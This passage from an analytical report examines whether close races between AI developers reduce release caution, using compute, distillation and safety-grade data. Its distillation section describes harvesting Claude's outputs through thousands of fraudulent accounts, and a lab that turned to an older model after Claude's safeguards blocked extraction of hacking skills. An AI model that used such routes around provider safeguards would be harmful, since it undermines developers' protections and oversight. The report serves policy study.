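Compute also helps developers find new methods. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than final training runs or serving customers. A company with more chips can try more ideas, so a compute lead may explain a series of leads from new methods.

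### How rivals get the chips

A developer needs more than money to close a compute gap. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster of computers had enough capacity for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had to train the model across several clusters at once, which forced the company to change how it managed the run.

Even so, xAI caught up with that run quickly, releasing Grok 4 less than five months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. xAI could catch up this fast because it was already building data centres while OpenAI trained its model. A compute lead lasts only as long as the gap between two companies' building schedules, which may be much shorter than the time needed to build a data centre.

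Chinese developers can't close the gap this way because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to them. The Economist's article says America's largest technology companies each have more of these chips than all of their Chinese competitors combined. On 16 November 2026 the US government said it would tighten the limits further, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Leads from more compute should therefore last longer over Chinese developers than over American ones.

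### How methods spread

Publication, as with DeepSeek's R1, is the easiest channel to trace, and it lets American companies borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

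Staff who change employers take their experience with them, including knowledge of failed ideas, which companies rarely publish. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Meta set no ECI record in the following year, so hiring people who know a method doesn't guarantee quick results.

Independent discovery is harder to prove, because a company that has copied a method has a strong incentive to claim it as its own. The best evidence is work that predates the leader's release, such as the algorithm DeepSeek published seven months before o1-preview. GPT-5.5 is another good case, because it came out too soon after Mythos Preview for OpenAI to have copied that model's hacking abilities.

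### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation requires only access to the leader's model, not a published method or an experienced employee. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on reasoning written by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on simple mathematics problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 3 per cent after training on questions and answers without the reasoning. On harder problems it reached only 12 to 16 per cent with the reasoning, compared with 11 per cent without it. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so hiding the full chain of thought, as OpenAI does, gives only partial protection.

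In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic caught it while it was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

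By September the numbers were much larger, as Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
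| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

DeepSeek trained its small models on about 800,000 examples of R1's outputs. Anthropic counted almost 190 times as many exchanges for Alibaba, though many of them may have been useless for training.

The figures come from Anthropic, which supports the chip restrictions that distillation undermines. US agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese firms, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry says the US government's accusations have no basis in fact or law.

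Even if the counts are right, they don't show how much distillation shortens leads. The Economist's article puts Chinese models three to six months behind and cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation. If he is right, distillation narrows the gap by roughly four to seven ECI points, but this is one expert's estimate.

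The history of the gap fits this only loosely. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that Anthropic counted, though the US agencies say distillation began in 2024. SCSP cautions that the scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering progress.

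ByteDance offers a rough comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He argued that distillation could narrow the gap but would hardly ever let a company overtake the leader. A technical reason to agree with him is that a model that imitates good answers doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that these mistakes build up over long tasks.

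Distillation affects how far behind the followers are more than it affects who leads, because the developers that set ECI records had few stronger models to copy. They mostly had to rely on their own methods and compute to overtake one another.

Leaders can also make copying harder. Anthropic now charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them, and says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. It may lose 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue as a result, and it doesn't claim that the measures will keep working. Rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to police.

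Safeguards against misuse may protect a lead too. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but found its defences too strong, so it turned to the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) records only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. These precautions also made the leader harder to copy, whereas in the 2013 race model every precaution makes the leader easier to overtake.

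### Whether AI research will make leads widen

All of these channels tend to narrow leads, but AI-assisted research could widen them, because a company with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner. If these gains compound, a lead of a few months could grow until rivals could not catch up.

Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview less than doubled the pace of its research. Staff had Mythos for 15 weeks before the public got Claude Fable 5. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have gained about four ECI points in that time over a rival with no AI help. Its main rivals had strong models of their own, so the real advantage was probably much smaller. Anthropic also credited its recent speed-up to human researchers.

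The scores don't yet show leads widening. OpenAI led by 5.0 points in April 2026. Anthropic was ahead just before OpenAI released Astra in September, which gave OpenAI a lead of only about two points. SCSP's later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158, a smaller gap than in November 2025. But a few months of scores can't rule out that leads have just begun to widen, and the public index excludes models that companies use only internally.

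Rivals can also use a leader's AI research assistants, because developers sell them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to collect training data, develop its training infrastructure and study model designs. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the sales that pay for its chips.

Some Chinese researchers think AI systems that build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. Such systems would also need a lot of compute, both to run and to test their ideas. If AI takes over most of the research, the number of researchers a company has will depend on how many chips it can spare. A large compute lead could then bring a steady supply of new methods that rivals with fewer chips can't match.

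## Caution set against closeness across the cases

The public record is detailed enough to compare ten leading releases, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The table sorts them by the gap between the best public models just before each release, from smallest to largest.

| Release | Gap before | Gap after | Catch-up time (days) | Source of the lead | Main signs of caution | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
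| GPT-4o | 0.7 ahead | 1.9 ahead | 38 | Unclear | One week for the main risk tests; system card 87 days late | Least |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 0.9 behind | 6.6 ahead | 130 | New method | Card at launch; METR tested | Middle |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 behind | 2 ahead | 67 or less | Unclear | Some training paused; hacking functions restricted | Most |
| o1 | 2.2 ahead | 8.4 ahead | 98 | New method | Card at launch; METR and two government institutes tested | Middle |
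| o3 | 2.2 behind | 2.2 ahead | 84 | Unclear | Some testers had only days; card at launch | Least |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.4 behind | Perhaps 3 ahead | 16 or more | New method, by Anthropic's account | Only about 50 organisations had access | Most |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 3.0 behind | 1.3 ahead | 56 | Unclear | Launch reportedly moved forward; card at launch | Least |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.3 behind | 3.0 ahead | 23 | Unclear | Card at launch | Middle |
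| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 6 behind | 2.2 ahead | 22 | Unclear | Card 22 days late | Least |
| GPT-4 | Not reliably measured | 6.5 ahead of Claude 2, four months later | 352 | Probably compute | Six months of safety work; card at launch | Most |

The last column sorts the releases into three rough groups. In the most careful group, the developer spent months on safety work or gave up sales by restricting a dangerous model. In the least careful group, the system card came weeks late or insiders described a squeezed schedule. The rest are in the middle. GPT-5.2 Pro could arguably move to a more careful group, because OpenAI published a full system card on launch day and the evidence of haste comes from press reports.

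The source of the lead is unclear for six of the ten, so the table can't show whether it affects caution.

### Counting the pairs

If closeness makes developers less careful, then of any two releases, the one with the wider gap should be handled more carefully. GPT-4o and o1 fit this prediction, because o1 had the wider gap and was released more carefully. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-preview do not fit it, because Google was about six points behind and still published no model card at launch.

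The ten releases form 33 pairs in which the two releases have different care ratings. In one of these pairs, o1 and o3, the gaps are equal. If GPT-4's gap before release was 6.5 points, the same as its later lead over Claude 2, then 18 of the other 32 pairs agree with the prediction and 14 disagree. This is very weak support, because assigning the same care ratings at random would produce a result at least this favourable more than a third of the time.

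The count also changes with small decisions about single releases:

| Change | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro moves to the middle group | 19 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro moves to the middle group | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-4 moves to the middle group | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-4's gap before release was 3.2 points | 16 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview's gap was 7 points | 21 | 11 |
| Gap after release used for every model | 23 | 9 |

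There are reasonable arguments for all of these changes. Google may have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the launch and only been slow to publish the results. OpenAI spent most of its six months testing versions of GPT-4 that it never released. The 3.2-point figure is the margin in Epoch AI's September scores between a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA-65B, the best rival model from before GPT-4 that has a score. Seven points is about six months of progress, and six months was the shortest lead Anthropic expected Mythos to have in hacking. Developers act on the gap they think exists, even if they are wrong about it.

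The last row is the best evidence for the closeness hypothesis in these ten releases. Including the new model in the gap makes sense because executives know how good their own unreleased model is. Random care ratings would fit the hypothesis this well only about one time in ten.

But a large gap after release also means that the developer has made a large advance. The three largest gaps followed the releases of o1, o1-preview and GPT-4, which were all much more capable than anything else on sale at the time. A developer might check such models thoroughly even if it had no rivals.

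### Was the laggard less careful?

Just before release, seven of the ten developers were behind and three were ahead. If being behind makes developers careless, the three should have taken more care than the seven. Comparing each of the three with each of the seven gives 21 pairs. The developer that was ahead took more care in eight pairs, less in six and the same in seven. Without GPT-4, it took more care in three pairs and less in six.

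The pattern would be much stronger, 18–2 instead of 8–6, if Mythos Preview and Astra were counted as releases by developers in the lead. They can look like restrained releases by leaders, just as o3 and GPT-5.2 can look like hurried replies by developers that were behind.

That count uses two different standards. Mythos Preview and Astra came from leading developers only if the new model itself is counted, and by that standard so did o3 and GPT-5.2. All ten releases probably put their developers ahead, which would leave no trailing developers to compare. Measured the same way, the four releases are very similar. Their developers were 2 to 3 points behind before release and 1.3 to about 3 points ahead afterwards, so neither closeness nor being behind can explain why two of the releases got so much more care.

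### Grok 4 and other developers further behind

All ten releases come from three companies that take turns in the lead, so they are weak evidence about developers that are usually behind. xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, is a useful check. xAI's best earlier model, Grok-3 mini, was 6.5 points behind OpenAI's o3-pro in Epoch AI's September scores. Grok 4 cut the gap to 0.6 points, but GPT-5 came out 29 days later and scored 3.1 points higher than Grok 4.

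Most of the evidence on xAI's caution is about the company as a whole. xAI did badly on both industry-wide indices and didn't meet the transparency index's standard for risk testing before release.

If Grok 4 goes in the least careful group on that basis, the closeness count changes from 18–14 to 18–19. DeepSeek-R1 could go there too, because DeepSeek was almost ten points behind and added safety tests to its paper only in a later version. With both in that group, the count is 18–25. The 2013 race model makes no prediction about developers this far behind, because only the leader's precautions matter in it. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 better fit the hypothesis that being behind raises risk, and they change its count from 8–6 to 12–6.

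xAI and DeepSeek may simply be less careful companies, however close the race is. Following the same companies over time removes such lasting differences. The next table sets changes in the Future of Life Institute's grades against changes in position, using Epoch AI's September scores.

| Developer | Points behind the best model, 2 December 2025 | Points behind the best model, 3 June 2026 | Safety grade |
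|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 20.0 | 9.2 | D to D+ |
| xAI | 6.2 | 9.6 | D to F |
| DeepSeek | 6.6 | 12.5 | D to F |
| Google | 0 | 7.1 | C, unchanged |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 4.0 | C+, unchanged |
| OpenAI | 2.8 | 0 | C+ to C |

Meta caught up and its grade improved, while xAI and DeepSeek fell further behind and their grades got worse. OpenAI moved from second place to first and its grade fell, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Google lost seven points, but its grade did not change.

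This is slightly better evidence than the pair count, because it compares each company with itself. But the grades cover much more than releases, and a company short of money or staff could fall behind and neglect safety at the same time.

### Did a bigger prize bring more haste?

The prize hypothesis predicts that every developer with a chance of winning will hurry, whatever its position. The money at stake rose throughout these years, so the hypothesis also predicts that later releases were less careful. The later release was more careful in 19 of the 33 pairs, and the earlier one in 14.

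A few individual cases fit the hypothesis better. For example, OpenAI's code red before GPT-5.2 was about keeping ChatGPT's users. The hypothesis also predicts the nearly even closeness count, since position should hardly matter if it is true. But even if position had a moderate effect, ten releases could easily produce a nearly even count.

The market may also have become harder for one company to win. Raman and colleagues studied traffic on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers in use rose by a factor of 2.7. This measure equals ten if ten developers have equal shares, and is close to one if one developer has nearly everything. Models within 150 rating points of the Arena leader handled 70 per cent of the traffic.

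On OpenRouter, then, a model can attract plenty of customers without being the best. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, so the same may not be true elsewhere. If it is, a few weeks in first place are worth less than they seem, and developers can wait without losing much. That could be part of the reason Anthropic and OpenAI accepted restrictions in 2026.

### More dangerous models get more care

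The four releases with similar positions in the race differed greatly in danger. OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" threshold and gave GPT-5.2 the same rating as the model before it. Mythos Preview and Astra could write working attacks on important software. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits.

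OpenAI's own assessments allow five of its releases to be ranked from least to most dangerous: GPT-4o, o1-preview, o3, GPT-5.2 and Astra. The more dangerous model was released with more care in five pairs and with less care in two. The hypothesis that close races make releases less careful is right about three of these seven pairs and wrong about four. Danger predicts care better than closeness does, but four of the five pairs it gets right include Astra.

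Danger alone can also explain why a developer restricts a release. The model by Landolt and colleagues supports giving Mythos Preview to defenders first, even though the model includes only one developer and so no race.

People do not always become more careful as the danger rises. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated which strategies would be stable in their experimental race. When the risk of losing everything could reach 90 per cent, the only stable strategy was to start with Safe development and then copy the opponent. When it could reach only 10 or 60 per cent, starting with Unsafe was stable. The real players did not distinguish between 60 and 90 per cent in this way.

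### Practice changed between 2023 and 2026

Google was several points behind before both of its Gemini releases. It launched the first without a model card and, after that release was criticized, launched the second with one.

Testing methods also changed, so a shorter test may now be as thorough as a longer one was in 2023. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using past ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before they knew the outcome. A developer with a tool like this could learn more in a week of testing than it could have in 2023.

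Outside testers seem to have lost time, though. In July 2026, some of them said they were getting days instead of weeks to study new models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Several testers often had to share one connection with a usage limit, so they couldn't run large tests before the launch. Developers were restricting their most dangerous models more while giving some outsiders less time, so whether 2024 or 2026 looks more careful can depend on which sign of caution is compared.

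### Hurried releases draw more reporting

Much of the evidence of haste comes from people who complained to journalists. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to keep companies' goodwill because companies give them access voluntarily. So a company can rush a release without anyone saying so. Gemini 3 Pro is in the middle group partly because no insider has publicly described a rush.

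The list of releases has a similar problem, because it includes only leading models. Swan writes in *Safety Versus Profits* that the complaints about o3 also covered GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the same week. GPT-4.1 scored seven points below Google's best model, so it isn't among the ten, but it may have been just as rushed.

Journalists may also look harder for haste when a race seems close, which would make the evidence that close races reduce caution look stronger than it is. They can nearly always point to a rival's release as the explanation. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) followed a set of models released between August 2025 and May 2026. From a randomly chosen day in that period, the median wait for the next release was 10.3 days.

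### Developers have different habits

OpenAI made seven of the ten releases. Among those seven, nine pairs agree with the closeness hypothesis and six disagree. Without GPT-4, four agree and six disagree, so OpenAI's releases show no clear pattern hidden by the full count of 18–14.

Habits matter more when comparing companies with those further behind. Wan and colleagues found that seven of 13 developers disclosed the stages of their releases, and that companies without published risk thresholds were often outside the United States. A company may publish little because of its home country's laws or its customers' demands, whatever its position in the race.

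### Caution can shrink a lead

Caution can also make a race closer, because a developer that waits gives its rivals time to improve. Astra came out two days after Claude Fable 5.1 and led it by two points. If OpenAI had released Astra in late August, its best rival would have been Claude Fable 5, and the lead would have been about four points.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether August was realistic. If it was, and Astra's lead counts as four points, the count based on the gap after release changes from 23–9 to 26–6, so delays could be hiding some of the effect that the closeness hypothesis predicts.

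A lead in points also does not reflect price. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40 per cent of the cost per task. OpenAI may have felt more secure than the tie suggests, and a developer that can offer the same quality for less money can tolerate a delay of a few weeks.

### Is there a larger study?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the link between closeness and caution on a large sample of real releases. In the most relevant studies, Fernández Domingos and Han measured caution only in a game, and Raman and colleagues measured the gaps between real models but not how carefully developers released them.

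*Racing to Release* (2026) also studies real releases, but it measures recognition from other users. It covers models that people adapted from existing open models and shared on Hugging Face. Models that took longer to come out got less recognition, as did those with more competitors nearby, although one sentence in the paper reports the opposite result for timing. These results give developers a reason to hurry, but the study doesn't measure whether they skip checks.

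A proper study would need many more cases. If closeness had a modest effect, with 60 per cent of pairs matching the prediction, researchers would need roughly 90 independent releases to have a good chance of detecting it. Epoch AI has scored more than enough models for that, but researchers lack the date each developer finished its model and the number of days it then spent testing.
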